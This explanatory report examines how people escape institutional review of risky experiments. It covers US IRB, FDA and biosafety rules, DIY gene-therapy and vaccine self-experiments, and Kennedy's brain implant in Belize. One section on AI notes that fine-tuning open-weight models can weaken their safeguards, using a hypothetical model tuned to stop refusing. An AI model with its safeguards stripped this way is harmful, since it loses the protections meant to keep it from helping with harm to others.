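# Oversight When Skilled Individuals Experiment Outside Institutions: Medicine, Gene Editing and AI

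## What is institutional review, and how does a person get outside it?

Institutional review is the approval and monitoring of research by a body other than the researcher. In medicine and biology that body is usually an ethics committee, a drug regulator or a biosafety committee, and a scientist at a university or drug company can rarely begin a risky experiment without satisfying at least one of them. The rules they enforce apply mostly to institutions, through the grants they accept, the staff they employ and the products they sell. A skilled person who needs no grant, employer or customer may fall outside the rules. Some people have flown abroad for gene therapies not approved in their own country. Others have injected themselves or edited genes in private laboratories. People can now also work outside institutions in artificial intelligence, because anyone can download some capable AI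 models and alter them at home.

### What the reviewers check

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects before it starts. This requirement comes mainly from the Common Rule, a federal regulation covering human research that federal agencies fund or conduct. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), an IRB must find that a study keeps risks to subjects as low as sound design allows, and that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Design matters because a badly designed study exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge. The IRB must also find that the researchers choose subjects fairly and will obtain informed consent. After approval, it re-examines riskier studies at least once a year, may send someone to observe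 the consent process, and can suspend a study after unexpected serious harm. University officials can block a study that the IRB has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has rejected.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks safety before an unapproved drug or gene therapy is given to people, and it requires an investigational new drug application (IND). Federal law forbids shipping a drug across state lines unless the FDA has approved it for marketing. The FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, a guide for drug developers, describes the IND as the way a sponsor, meaning whoever takes responsibility for the trial, obtains an exemption from that ban. The sponsor submits animal data, manufacturing details, the trial plan and the investigators' qualifications, and promises to obtain IRB review. It then waits 30 days while the FDA looks for unreasonable risk. According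 to the NIH Clinical Center, the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the FDA also wants later-phase trials to be good enough to show whether the drug works.

An institutional biosafety committee reviews containment for experiments that join, copy or synthesize DNA or RNA, checking that the procedures, staff and facilities are adequate for the work. The NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, part of the agency's policy for grant recipients, requires these committees to post the minutes of meetings held since June 2025 on a public website.

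### The hooks

Each of these bodies has authority over an experiment only if some fact, called a regulatory hook, brings the activity under a rule. The main hooks are federal funding, an employer's policy, the sale of a product, the location of the work, a professional licence, and a journal's conditions for publication.

Joan Pruitt is a hypothetical molecular biologist at a US university. She has designed a DNA construct that she hopes will lower cholesterol for years after a single injection, and she wants to try it on herself and three volunteers.

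**Federal money.** The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if the agency has adopted the rule. If an NIH grant pays for Pruitt's study, an IRB must approve it. If she pays from her savings instead, the grant no longer brings in the Common Rule, but the biosafety committee must still review the project. NIH applies its guidelines to every project of this kind at an organization that receives NIH support for such DNA work, whoever pays for the project. If the university lets her go ahead without review, NIH can suspend or end its awards for DNA work there, or require prior approval for the university's other DNA projects. Her colleagues could lose their grants over an experiment she paid for herself, so the university has a strong reason to stop her.

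**An employer's policy.** Universities often send all human research by their staff to an IRB, funded or not. Patricia Zettler, Jacob Sherkow and Christi Guerrini, three scholars of law and medical ethics, note in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Genetic Self-Experimentation as Biomedical Research* that some also require approval when researchers experiment on themselves. If Pruitt resigns and sets up a bench in her garage, the university's two committees have no further say, because she has left the university.

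**Sale of a product.** The FDA is harder to avoid. US law defines a drug to include anything "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and a cholesterol-lowering construct plainly fits. Zettler and her co-authors think the FDA's authority would also cover a gene-editing kit sold for use on the human body. FDA rules can also apply without a sale. ITHS, a translational research institute in Seattle, describes a clinical investigation as any experiment that gives a drug to one or more human subjects, or uses it on them. By that description, Pruitt's experiment on three volunteers is a clinical investigation even if she charges them nothing. Some studies are exempt, but only if the drug is already lawfully on the US market, and hers is not. She therefore needs an IND, which includes a promise of IRB review, so resigning does not free her from ethics review. If she injects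 only herself, the law is much less settled.

Pruitt might make the construct and give the injections abroad. The Common Rule applies to federally funded research overseas, although an agency head may accept a foreign institution's procedures if they protect subjects at least as well. Pruitt has no federal funding to bring the work under that rule. The IND requirement applies to drugs transported in the United States or given to people there, and offshore clinics have built a business on that limit. Moving between states can also change a researcher's obligations. New York has its own research rules, and the Common Rule leaves in force any state or tribal law that gives subjects more protection.

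**A professional licence.** Pruitt has a doctorate but no medical licence, so no medical board can discipline her. A physician who injected the volunteers for her could lose their licence. The FDA also relies on physicians, because an individual who wants to run a trial files an investigator IND, and the agency describes the filer as a physician who directs the drug's administration. If Pruitt injected the volunteers herself, she would risk a charge of practising medicine without a licence.

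Medical journals commonly ask authors to state which ethics committee approved a human study. Pruitt would have no committee to name, so her paper would probably go no further. This requirement applies only after the experiment is over, and only to someone who wants a journal article, so she can avoid it by putting her results on a website.

A few rules apply without any of these conditions because they cover the material itself. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture regulate the possession, use and transfer of "select agents", which are dangerous pathogens and toxins on a federal list. Those rules apply in a garage too, but nothing in Pruitt's construct is on the list.

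### The ethics gap

Many people who do health research meet none of these conditions. The Living Library's *Unregulated Health Research Using Mobile Devices*, which carries the abstract of an article by Mark Rothstein and colleagues, lists independent researchers, citizen scientists, patient-led groups and self-experimenters among them. According to the abstract, federal research rules do not cover these people because they neither receive federal money nor plan to ask the FDA to approve a product. The article is about research with phones, health apps and consumer genetic tests. Someone who injects volunteers with an unapproved drug is in a different position, as Pruitt's case shows, because the FDA's requirement applies whether or not they plan to seek approval.

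Scholars of citizen science, meaning research by people outside the professions, call the lack of review the "ethics gap". The term comes from an article by Wiggins and Wilbanks, which Patrick-Lake and Goldsack discuss in a short commentary, *Mind the Gap*. Patrick-Lake and Goldsack are enthusiastic about citizen science because patient communities can spot relevant questions and speed up research, but the breadth of the gap alarms them. They argue that legal protection has not kept up as both the science and the risk moved out of the clinic. They note that the government revised the Common Rule against the advice of the National Academies, which wanted an independent commission to rethink the whole framework first, and they consider the changes incremental at best.

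Wiggins and Wilbanks ask whether the terms of use that people click through in a health app could count as informed consent. Such terms would fall short of the Common Rule, which requires the key information to come first, in language the subject can understand, with a chance to discuss it. The rule also forbids any wording that makes subjects give up their legal rights.

*Mind the Gap* is a call to action and does not count people harmed, so it is better evidence that the rules do not apply than that their absence causes harm. The gap is also limited to advance review. Anyone Pruitt deceived or injured could still sue her, and prosecutors could still charge her with fraud or assault. Not all of the gap is a mistake, either. Zettler, Sherkow and Guerrini argue that a hands-off approach to self-experiments makes sense in many ways, since people cannot coerce themselves into their own studies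 and it is generally accepted that adults may take risks with their own bodies. To protect participants without discouraging independent inquiry, Rothstein and colleagues propose education, consultation, transparency and self-governance alongside some regulation.

### Three ways out

Exit means running an experiment outside the review that would normally apply, lawfully or not. Pruitt can do this in three ways. She can leave the institution, which frees her from its policies but usually means giving up federal money. She can leave the country, which puts the injection outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Or she can make the construct only for her own use, so that there is no product for sale and there are no volunteers. A determined person would probably combine these routes.

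The route alone does not determine whether the exit is lawful. Suppose Pruitt takes her construct to a clinic overseas. If the host country's regulator knows what is in the vial and permits the injection, her exit is lawful. If she tells customs and the clinic that the vial holds vitamins, she has exited by deception. If the host country has no rule on gene therapy, nobody has permitted or forbidden the injection. At home, a researcher can likewise exit lawfully by resigning from a university, or by deception if she keeps the job and files a false protocol with its IRB.

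These ways of getting outside review need very different remedies. Existing law already forbids most deception, so the authorities need a way to detect it. Where no rule exists, someone has to write one, and it may come after the experiment. When a person leaves review lawfully, there is no violation to enforce against. Anyone who objects has to argue for a stricter law and answer the argument that the freedom to leave is worth keeping.

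### Who bears the risk

How much other people should worry about someone leaving institutional review depends on who can get hurt. That may be the experimenter, others who have agreed to take part, or people who never agreed. Risk to the last group is called third-party risk.

The case for leaving Pruitt alone is strongest when she injects only herself, and it weakens if the change passes to others. Zettler and her co-authors observe that genetic self-experiments may affect more than the "self" when they alter germline cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm, because any later children would inherit the change. They also note that self-experimenters may be ill-informed, or seriously ill and desperate for a cure, which makes their choice less free than it looks.

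Much depends on how good the volunteers' consent is. Under institutional review, a board reads the consent form before anyone signs it. Without that review, Pruitt writes the form, judges whether her volunteers have understood it, and can add a waiver of liability that the Common Rule would prohibit, although a court might refuse to enforce it.

Institutional review gives third parties only limited protection. The Common Rule directs an IRB to weigh risks to subjects, and it defines a subject as a living individual about whom the investigator gathers information or specimens. A neighbour who catches an infection from a volunteer does not obviously qualify. The rule also tells the board not to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", so an IRB could properly approve a study that is safe for its participants but whose published result would help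 someone poison people. Biosafety committees protect outsiders against accidental release, but not against what a reader later does with the findings. A researcher who avoids an IRB therefore mainly takes protection away from her volunteers, and strangers lose more if she avoids a biosafety committee.

### Models, weights and the missing permit

Strangers are also the most exposed to the misuse of AI. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer sets these numbers through training, in which the program processes huge amounts of text or other data and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights step by step to improve the program's output. Training compute is the number of calculations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some laws have rules that apply once training compute reaches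 a set amount, known as a compute threshold.

A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Users send it requests, and the developer can refuse them, keep records or close an account. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Once the weights are public, the developer loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The most common alteration is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of new data. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour for a tiny fraction of the original cost, and it can weaken the model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harm.

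Suppose Pruitt downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on her laboratory notes, so that it helps plan her constructs and stops refusing to answer her questions. No one would have reviewed this work even if she had kept her job and her grant, because no rule covers it. An IRB would not review it because it has no human subjects. Biosafety committees review molecules, the FDA regulates drugs, and no profession licenses people to alter models.

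As of early December 2026, nobody in the United States needs prior approval to train or alter an AI model. The closest thing to a federal scheme is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit. According to Just Security, an online forum on national security law, the president could not have created a permit system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

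Critics on the right and the left think the word "voluntary" is misleading. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as a de facto preapproval regime. By then the administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. After officials settled the details in August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same conclusion. If these critics are right, large American developers do need a kind of permission, but it is permission to release a model. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government has leverage because it stands between the company and its revenue, but Pruitt has no revenue to protect.

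The federal scheme also seems to exempt the models she would use. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption in August, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described it as covering open-weight models from US companies. The exemption's exact scope is unclear because the White House has not published the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not determine.

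Other American measures have the same target. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six large AI companies signed an accord with the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is also voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, finds a wider consensus forming that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The state laws oblige companies to describe what they do, but none of these measures requires them to get a permit.

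The rules abroad are less certain, but the best-known ones do not appear to require a permit for training either. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and to assess and document risks, but they do not have to wait for approval. China goes further. The James Madison Institute, which cites the country as a warning, writes that the Chinese government can veto which AI products its citizens use and what those products say. That veto controls what reaches the public, and a person who alters a model for private use is not offering it to the public.

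Congress may change the American position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress on December 4, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which the paper says would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. As the paper describes them, the bills are about companies that build advanced models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval only for a release. Under that rule, Pruitt could fine-tune her model without approval if she did not release it.

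## Does the law reach people who experiment on themselves?

American law covers most of the activities around a self-experiment, including selling materials, shipping them across state lines and using a university's laboratory. It probably does not cover someone who makes a substance at home and takes it alone. In October 2017 two men tested that limit by injecting themselves with unapproved gene therapies on camera, two weeks apart.

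### Two injections on camera

CRISPR is a gene-editing tool in which a guide molecule leads a cutting protein to a chosen stretch of DNA. Guerrini, Spencer and Zettler explain in *DIY CRISPR* (2019) that the tool is cheaper and easier to use than earlier ones, so people without doctorates or large budgets can work with it in school, community and home laboratories.

Josiah Zayner has a doctorate in molecular biophysics and once worked for NASA on engineering bacteria for Mars. He left to start The Odin, an online shop that sells genetic-engineering kits to amateurs. On October 3, 2017, he led a conference workshop on how to modify your own genes with CRISPR. Halfway through, someone in the audience asked what was stopping him from following his own instructions. He then injected his forearm in front of the room and a live stream. He intended the injection to switch off his myostatin gene,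 because animals without a working copy grow unusually large muscles.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Biohackers Disregard FDA Warning on DIY Gene Therapy* (2017), experts expected amateur gene therapies to be too weak to do much, though the foreign DNA could provoke an immune reaction. Zayner later regretted how he had staged the event. He thought it had hidden the year and a half of experiments behind it and led others to inject themselves with "gene therapies" backed by little science.

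Tristan Roberts, who has HIV, injected himself on October 17, according to Stanford Law School. The BBC's *Why I injected myself with an untested gene therapy* describes him streaming on Facebook from a friend's living room with Aaron Traywick beside him. Traywick ran Ascendance Biomedical, the small company that supplied the vials. Roberts hoped the treatment would make his body produce antibodies against the virus. He had stopped taking standard HIV drugs two years earlier. Live Science's *'Biohacker' Who Injected Himself with DIY Herpes Treatment Found Dead* reports that Roberts's viral load was higher a month after the injection.

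Both men injected themselves, but only Zayner was testing his own work. Ascendance chose what Roberts injected and planned to offer it to the public within months if it worked. In an ordinary trial, Roberts would be a research subject and Ascendance would be the sponsor, and it would need an IND. Traywick told MIT Technology Review that the company did not have one. He said the experiment was legal because Ascendance had not charged Roberts.

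### What the FDA called illegal

On November 21, 2017, the FDA posted a short notice titled *Information About Self-Administration of Gene Therapy*. The agency stated that it considers any use of CRISPR in humans to be gene therapy, and that clinical studies of gene therapy need an IND before they start in the United States. It wrote of gene therapies intended for self-administration, and of kits for making them, that "The sale of these products is against the law." Its only caution to consumers was to check that any gene therapy they were considering had FDA approval or was under study with proper oversight. The FDA did not call self-injection illegal anywhere in the notice, and Patricia Zettler wrote at the time, in *Decoding FDA's Statement on DIY Gene Therapies*, that the agency had not accused people who experiment on themselves of breaking the law.

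The FDA did not conclude in its notice that people who edit their own genes need an IND. A strict reader might infer this from the notice's first two points, that any use of CRISPR in a human is gene therapy and that a study of gene therapy needs an IND. In *DIY CRISPR*, Guerrini and colleagues think the agency probably cannot regulate people who make and take a treatment themselves, unless they bought a product intended for human use.

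Congress built the FDA's authority around products and their intended uses. The main prohibition bans shipping unapproved drugs across state lines. A separate provision covers drugs made and handed over within one state from ingredients that came from another, but only while the drug is "held for sale". Suppose Joan Pruitt, the hypothetical biologist with the cholesterol construct, orders ordinary laboratory reagents, makes the construct at home and injects only herself. She ships nothing and holds nothing for sale, and her suppliers never intended the reagents for human use.

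This reading of the law does not help Traywick much. He relied on the word "sale" in the FDA's notice, but Zettler points out that most of the statute's prohibitions are broader. It is probably enough that the product or one of its components crossed a state line, and the BBC reports that researchers around the country had put the vials together. His best precedent would have been *United States v. Geborde*, in which a federal appeals court held that a man who gave home-made GHB, a recreational drug, to his friends had not held it for sale. Zettler doubts that the same reasoning would protect a company giving away its product.

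Zayner's position was harder to attack. The Odin had begun selling, for $20, DNA with instructions for disabling the human myostatin gene, along with a warning that it was "not injectable or meant for direct human use". A buyer would have had to multiply and purify the DNA, then find a way to get it into cells. Zayner argued that what customers did with it was not up to him, but he also said that some might use it and that he didn't really have a problem with that. The FDA does not have to accept a seller's disclaimer. It can consider the product's design, and Guerrini and colleagues suggest that it might also consider online videos of executives using their products on themselves. Whether it can rely solely on a seller's knowledge of customers' plans is more controversial.

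So the FDA had an arguable case against The Odin and a stronger one against Ascendance. It declined to say which products it had in mind, and both companies said they would carry on. By 2019 it had not publicly taken significant enforcement action against do-it-yourself gene editing. Guerrini and colleagues suggest that the agency may have considered it a low priority, or doubted that it could prove intended use. In a clearer case, The Odin stopped selling a kit for making glow-in-the-dark beer after FDA officials reportedly told Zayner that the yeast was an unsafe colour additive.

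Ascendance soon fell apart, but not because of the FDA. Early in 2018 Traywick injected himself with a herpes treatment at a biohacking conference. Williams, in *Biohacker Injects DIY Herpes Vaccine on Facebook Live*, reports that by mid-February several associates had left, including the man who developed the treatment, and that Roberts was calling Traywick a "scam artist". Traywick died that April, aged 28, and police said they had no evidence of foul play.

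### California's two attempts

California first tried to use its medical licensing law. In May 2019 investigators at the state's Department of Consumer Affairs wrote to Zayner about a complaint that he was practising medicine without a licence. The offence carries up to three years in jail and a $10,000 fine, according to MIT Technology Review (2019). Zayner replied publicly that he had never given anyone anything to inject or sold a treatment. He said the state was pursuing him for experimenting on himself and for sharing knowledge that was already public.

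The state dropped the investigation in late 2019. Guerrini, Sherkow and Zettler report this in *Finding a Regulatory Balance for Genetic Biohacking* but don't give the reason. They think that genetic self-experimentation alone is unlikely to count as practising medicine, although states define the practice of medicine differently. A state would have a better case against a biohacker who treated other people or claimed to be able to.

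The second attempt was a new law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 180* (2019), which the governor signed that July. It forbids anyone to sell a "gene therapy kit" in the state without a notice, on the website and on the package, that the kit is not for self-administration. Legislators wrote in the bill that companies had marketed CRISPR kits for self-administration. But Progress Educational Trust (2019), a British genetics charity, reported that nobody was then selling a kit for human use in California. Zayner had once marketed one targeting the muscle gene but had withdrawn it. According to Futurism, when reporters asked the bill's author, Senator Ling Ling Chang, for examples of products it would affect, she sent a link to a kit from The Odin. Zayner said that the law was obviously aimed at him.

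It is hard to find a product that the law would affect. The bill defines gene therapy as giving someone genetic material "for therapeutic use", and a gene therapy kit as a collection of materials sold to facilitate gene therapy experiments. Kits for editing bacteria or yeast, which are what amateurs mostly buy, do not seem to fit. A kit for building bigger muscles might not fit either, because its purpose is arguably enhancement rather than therapy, and a single vial of DNA may not count as a collection of materials. A kit for treating yourself would fit, but the FDA already regards its sale as illegal, and a label would not make it legal. That leaves kits sold to professional laboratories for gene therapy research, whose buyers have little need for the warning.

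The law also places no duty on the buyer, does not mention gifts, and sets no penalty of its own. It might help some sellers, who could cite the label as evidence that they never intended human use. The FDA could still disregard the label, as it could with Zayner's disclaimer. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22949.50* (2019) took effect in January 2020 and is still in the state's 2026 code.

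Germany prohibits gene editing outside licensed facilities, including with do-it-yourself kits, as Guerrini and colleagues note in *DIY CRISPR*. The United States has no such federal law. In Germany, Pruitt would break the law as soon as she started editing genes in her garage, and nobody would need to prove what she meant to do with the result. The rule also covers amateurs who edit yeast in their kitchens with no intention of injecting anything. Because it is about gene editing, it would not obviously apply to someone who made a different kind of medicine at home.

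### When a self-experiment counts as regulated research

In July 2020, scientists in the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RaDVaC) reported that they had taken a COVID-19 vaccine they had made themselves, through the nose. Members included Preston Estep, a genome scientist, and George Church, a Harvard geneticist who had supervised Estep's doctorate. The vaccine consisted of synthetic peptides, short pieces of protein that resemble parts of the virus. RaDVaC published instructions online and, within weeks, had delivered materials to 70 people. It stated clearly that the FDA had not reviewed the vaccine. One of its leading scientists said that the agency could not stop people who were just making the vaccine and taking it themselves.

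Guerrini, Sherkow and colleagues (2020) answered in the journal *Science* that the belief behind this remark, that self-experimentation is never subject to the FDA or to ethics review, is wrong. They make two separate legal arguments. The one about the FDA has four steps:

1. Federal law lets the FDA regulate vaccines that cross state lines, including components such as reagents.
2. This authority holds whether a company or an amateur developed the vaccine, whether a nurse or the patient administers it and, in many cases, whether or not anyone pays.
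3. RaDVaC supplied other people with materials for making its vaccine.
4. The FDA can therefore regulate that supply, even though each recipient makes and takes the vaccine alone.

The argument about ethics review relies on the rules of research institutions:

1. Most self-experiments are neither federally conducted nor federally funded, so the Common Rule does not itself require an IRB's approval.
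2. Institutions' own policies generally require it anyway for research in which the institution is "engaged", for instance because the work uses its premises or resources.
3. A self-experiment can meet the Common Rule's definition of research.
4. A self-experimenter whose institution is engaged in the work therefore probably needs an IRB's approval.

The FDA argument depends on distributing materials to others. Guerrini and colleagues accept that the agency has no authority over someone who makes a vaccine entirely from things around the house, or over someone who only publishes instructions. If RaDVaC had posted its instructions and supplied nothing, the third step would fail. The ethics-review argument applies even when nothing is distributed, so a professor who tested a vaccine on herself in a university laboratory and told nobody would probably still need approval. But this argument requires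 an institution to be engaged in the research. Guerrini and colleagues thought that RaDVaC's early work clearly counted as research, but they found no evidence that any institution was engaged in it.

They overstate their case in one place, writing that the FDA said in 2017 that its gene therapy requirements applied to any distribution of gene-editing materials intended for use in humans. The FDA's sentence about illegality mentioned only sale. The statute itself supports their broader reading, for the reasons Zettler gave, so their conclusion is probably still right. But an amateur who read only the notice could easily have believed, as Traywick did, that giving materials away was allowed. That is a good reason to adopt their main recommendation, that the FDA publish a clear statement on home-made vaccines, as it had on gene therapy kits. They also wanted the agency to appoint staff who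 could answer amateurs' questions.

The exact limits of the FDA's authority are also unclear. The 2020 article places a vaccine made from household materials outside them, while *DIY CRISPR* describes a wider gap that includes people who buy materials not meant for human use. Someone who orders research chemicals from another state is outside the FDA's authority according to *DIY CRISPR*, but not clearly so according to the 2020 article. *DIY CRISPR* also describes the relevant rules as almost entirely untested in amateur biology. In one vaccine case, the FDA sent a warning letter to the company North Coast Biologics, but its founder had sold an unapproved COVID-19 vaccine and given it to about 30 people, so the case went beyond self-experimentation.

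### RaDVaC's reply

Estep and Church replied in *Science* that December with *Transparency is key to ethical vaccine research* (2020). They defend the project on ethical grounds, and do not dispute the legal argument or discuss the FDA's authority over the materials they had supplied. They write that other scientists were privately vaccinating themselves with unpublished designs, and that the critics had left those scientists alone. RaDVaC had opened its design to everyone, and they think that keeping vaccines for a privileged few was more likely to damage public trust. They concede that rapid design changes and self-experimentation are incompatible with normal IRB oversight and standard clinical trials, but they see this as a strength because delay was causing deaths.

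They reported that more than a hundred people had tried the vaccines, with short-term safety results much like those of comparable nasal vaccines in earlier trials. They worried more that a vaccine could, in rare cases, make a later infection worse, and argued that trials before approval would probably miss this long-term problem too.

In the same exchange of letters, Guerrini and her co-authors reply that IRBs and flexible trial designs had already handled both self-experiments and studies that change as they go, so the claimed incompatibility is not real. They add that openness does not make up for a lack of evidence. In a second reply, Arthur Caplan and Alison Bateman-House, bioethicists at New York University, list what the project lacked: animal and dosage studies, independent review, a plan to follow up its users, and help or compensation for anyone it harmed.

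The critics have the stronger argument about evidence. Testing the vaccine on a hundred volunteers without systematic follow-up could reveal common, immediate side effects but little else, and the group had published no data on whether the vaccine worked. Estep and Church are right that ordinary trials can miss rare long-term harms, but that is no reason to think their own vaccine had none. Their complaint about double standards is fairer. Scientists who vaccinated themselves in secret told the public even less than RaDVaC did, although they also gave strangers nothing to copy.

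### Bodies, colleagues and imitators

The moral case for leaving self-experimenters alone usually starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrain people only to prevent harm to others. Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, in *Self-experimentation with vaccines*, accept that the principle would protect an experiment that endangered nobody else, but they doubt that taking a home-made vaccine in a pandemic meets that condition. A person who wrongly believed themselves immune might take more risks and infect others, and someone with a bad reaction would need a hospital bed when beds were short. They also distinguish between the vaccine's designers, who could give highly informed consent, and the strangers who downloaded the instructions. RaDVaC's paper asked readers to confirm that they were consenting adults who took responsibility for using the information, which is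 much less than a clinical trial would do.

Defenders of self-experimentation also have some historical support. The Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, rules out experiments expected to kill or disable, except, perhaps, those in which the experimenting physicians also serve as subjects. Scientific American notes that investigators had served as subjects in earlier yellow fever research, and that later codes of ethics abandoned the idea. *Going first*, an article in a Swiss medical journal, reports that researchers saw going first as an ethical way to do science until the late twentieth century, though some self-experiments ended in disability or death. Radvac's *The Bioethics of DIY Vaccine Projects*, an essay defending the group, appeals to the same tradition of researchers testing on themselves before others.

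The Nuremberg clause offers defenders of self-experimentation only limited support. It concerned physicians who joined their own subjects in a dangerous study, presumably because doctors who shared the danger would not be reckless with other people's lives. It did not give researchers a general licence to experiment alone. Sharing a risk also shows only that the researcher is willing to take it, and a confident or ambitious researcher may accept odds that a well-informed volunteer would refuse.

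People who experiment on themselves can also put pressure on those around them. If the head of a laboratory takes an experimental vaccine, a junior colleague may find it awkward to refuse. An IRB would look for that kind of pressure, but a group of friends working outside institutions has nobody responsible for doing so. Guerrini and colleagues raise this danger in *DIY CRISPR* and cite a forum user who planned CRISPR self-experiments with "close friends". Caplan and Bateman-House accused RaDVaC's members of recruiting friends. The essay in RaDVaC's defence says there was no evidence of recruitment, and that friends of the team had approached the group themselves and been told to study its paper first. Even if nobody was recruited, friends could still have felt pressure to take part.

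The evidence for imitation is better, although much of it comes from Zayner himself. He said he received "literally hundreds" of emails in the days after his injection from people who wanted to do the same. Guerrini and colleagues had found few known cases of CRISPR self-experimentation by 2019, so most of those people probably never went through with it. But the FDA has no authority over instructions alone, which are enough for someone to copy an experiment. The law therefore doesn't cover the part of RaDVaC's project that most troubles its ethical critics, which is publishing a recipe for strangers.

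Nobody in the dispute over public trust measured it. Guerrini and colleagues feared that a failed home-made vaccine would make people suspicious of all vaccines, while Estep and Church thought secrecy would do more damage. One passage in Estep and Church's letter gives the critics some support, because a hesitant reader could have taken it as a reason to delay vaccination. In the month the FDA authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines, they wrote that they had less confidence in the first vaccines to reach the market because regulation had locked in those designs early in the pandemic.

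RaDVaC's members faced consequences, though not from a regulator. The Harvard Crimson's *The Fringes of the Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports that Estep took leave from the Harvard-affiliated Personal Genome Project, partly because of the outrage. JOGL, an online community for open science, refused to give RaDVaC a platform. Two people interviewed for *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* attributed the refusal to the community's ethical norms, which ruled out self-testing, though JOGL had never formally reviewed the vaccine. Journals may be able to impose a similar consequence by declining to publish self-experiments. *Self-censorship*, a 2025 article on whether they should, discusses a scientist named Halassy who treated herself with live viruses. The viruses had a good safety record, but they could in principle have spread to people close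 to her.

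## What can a regulator do when the procedure happens abroad?

In 2017 an FDA spokeswoman declined to comment on a herpes vaccine trial in the Caribbean, but said the agency has no jurisdiction over offshore trials that don't seek its approval, according to KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched 'Rogue' Trial*. She said it does have jurisdiction if someone exports an unapproved vaccine from the United States for research or injects it on US soil. The FDA can therefore act on whatever part of an experiment happens in the United States. A neurologist who went to Belize for a brain implant did most of his research in Georgia, while some companies now selling gene therapy in the Caribbean rely on the United States for little besides customers.

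### Philip Kennedy's electrodes

Philip Kennedy, a neurologist in the Atlanta area, has spent decades developing brain-computer interfaces, which record brain cell activity and turn it into commands for a machine. His electrodes let a paralysed Vietnam veteran learn to move a computer cursor by thought. Kennedy then turned to speech, hoping to give at least 100 useful words to people who are "locked in", meaning conscious but paralysed and mute.

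By 2014 Kennedy's work had stopped. Proto (2017), a magazine published by Massachusetts General Hospital, reports that the FDA had revoked its approval for using his implants in people. The agency now required him to show that they were safe and sterile, but his supplier would not release the information. *This man flew to Belize and paid $94,000* (Lewis) reports that his funding had also run out. Kennedy had a scientific reason to want a healthy subject as well. When researchers ask a locked-in patient to say a sound silently, they have to assume that the patient did so and check afterwards by asking for an eye movement. Someone who can talk could say the sound aloud, repeat it silently, and mark the moment of each. Kennedy thought that most people would refuse to volunteer, so he chose himself.

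Kennedy was 67 and healthy when a surgeon he had trained opened his skull at a small hospital in Belize that June. The operation took 12 hours. His blood pressure spiked, his brain swelled, and he woke unable to speak or move. He recovered, and four months later he went back so that surgeons could place the electronics under his scalp. Only three of the transmitters fitted, which left five of the eight pairs of electrode wires unconnected. He had planned to keep the implant for years, but the wound did not heal, and after a few weeks surgeons at a hospital in Georgia removed it.

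Reports of what he paid conflict. The headline on Lewis's article suggests that the implant in Belize cost $94,000, but the article, which draws on MIT Technology Review's reporting, lists $25,000 for the surgeons in Belize and $94,000 for the later removal. Proto reports that he paid $60,000 out of pocket. That would fit if an insurer paid part of the American bill, though neither article mentions insurance. If Lewis's figures are right, the operation in Belize cost about a quarter as much as the removal in the United States.

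Kennedy did get recordings, and *Slow Firing Single Units Are Essential for Optimal Decoding of Silent Speech* (Ganesh, Cervantes and Kennedy, 2022) analyses how 23 individual brain cells fired while he said speech sounds silently. Software identified the sounds correctly about 96% of the time. Accuracy fell to 80% without the slow-firing cells and to 64% without the fastest ones, so the team argues that a speech device should use both slow and fast cells. The recordings cover a few weeks and one man, and the team tried many sorting methods before choosing the ones that did best. The bioethicist Laura Specker Sullivan told Proto that nobody else was working with Kennedy's electrodes, so other scientists could not easily verify his results.

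The 2022 paper names two committees that approved Kennedy's work, the Belize Committee on Human Experimentation and the Human Investigation Committee of Neural Signals, which is Kennedy's own company. The company's committee hardly counts as independent review. The Belize committee might, but the paper gives no details of what it examined.

### William Halford's trial on St Kitts

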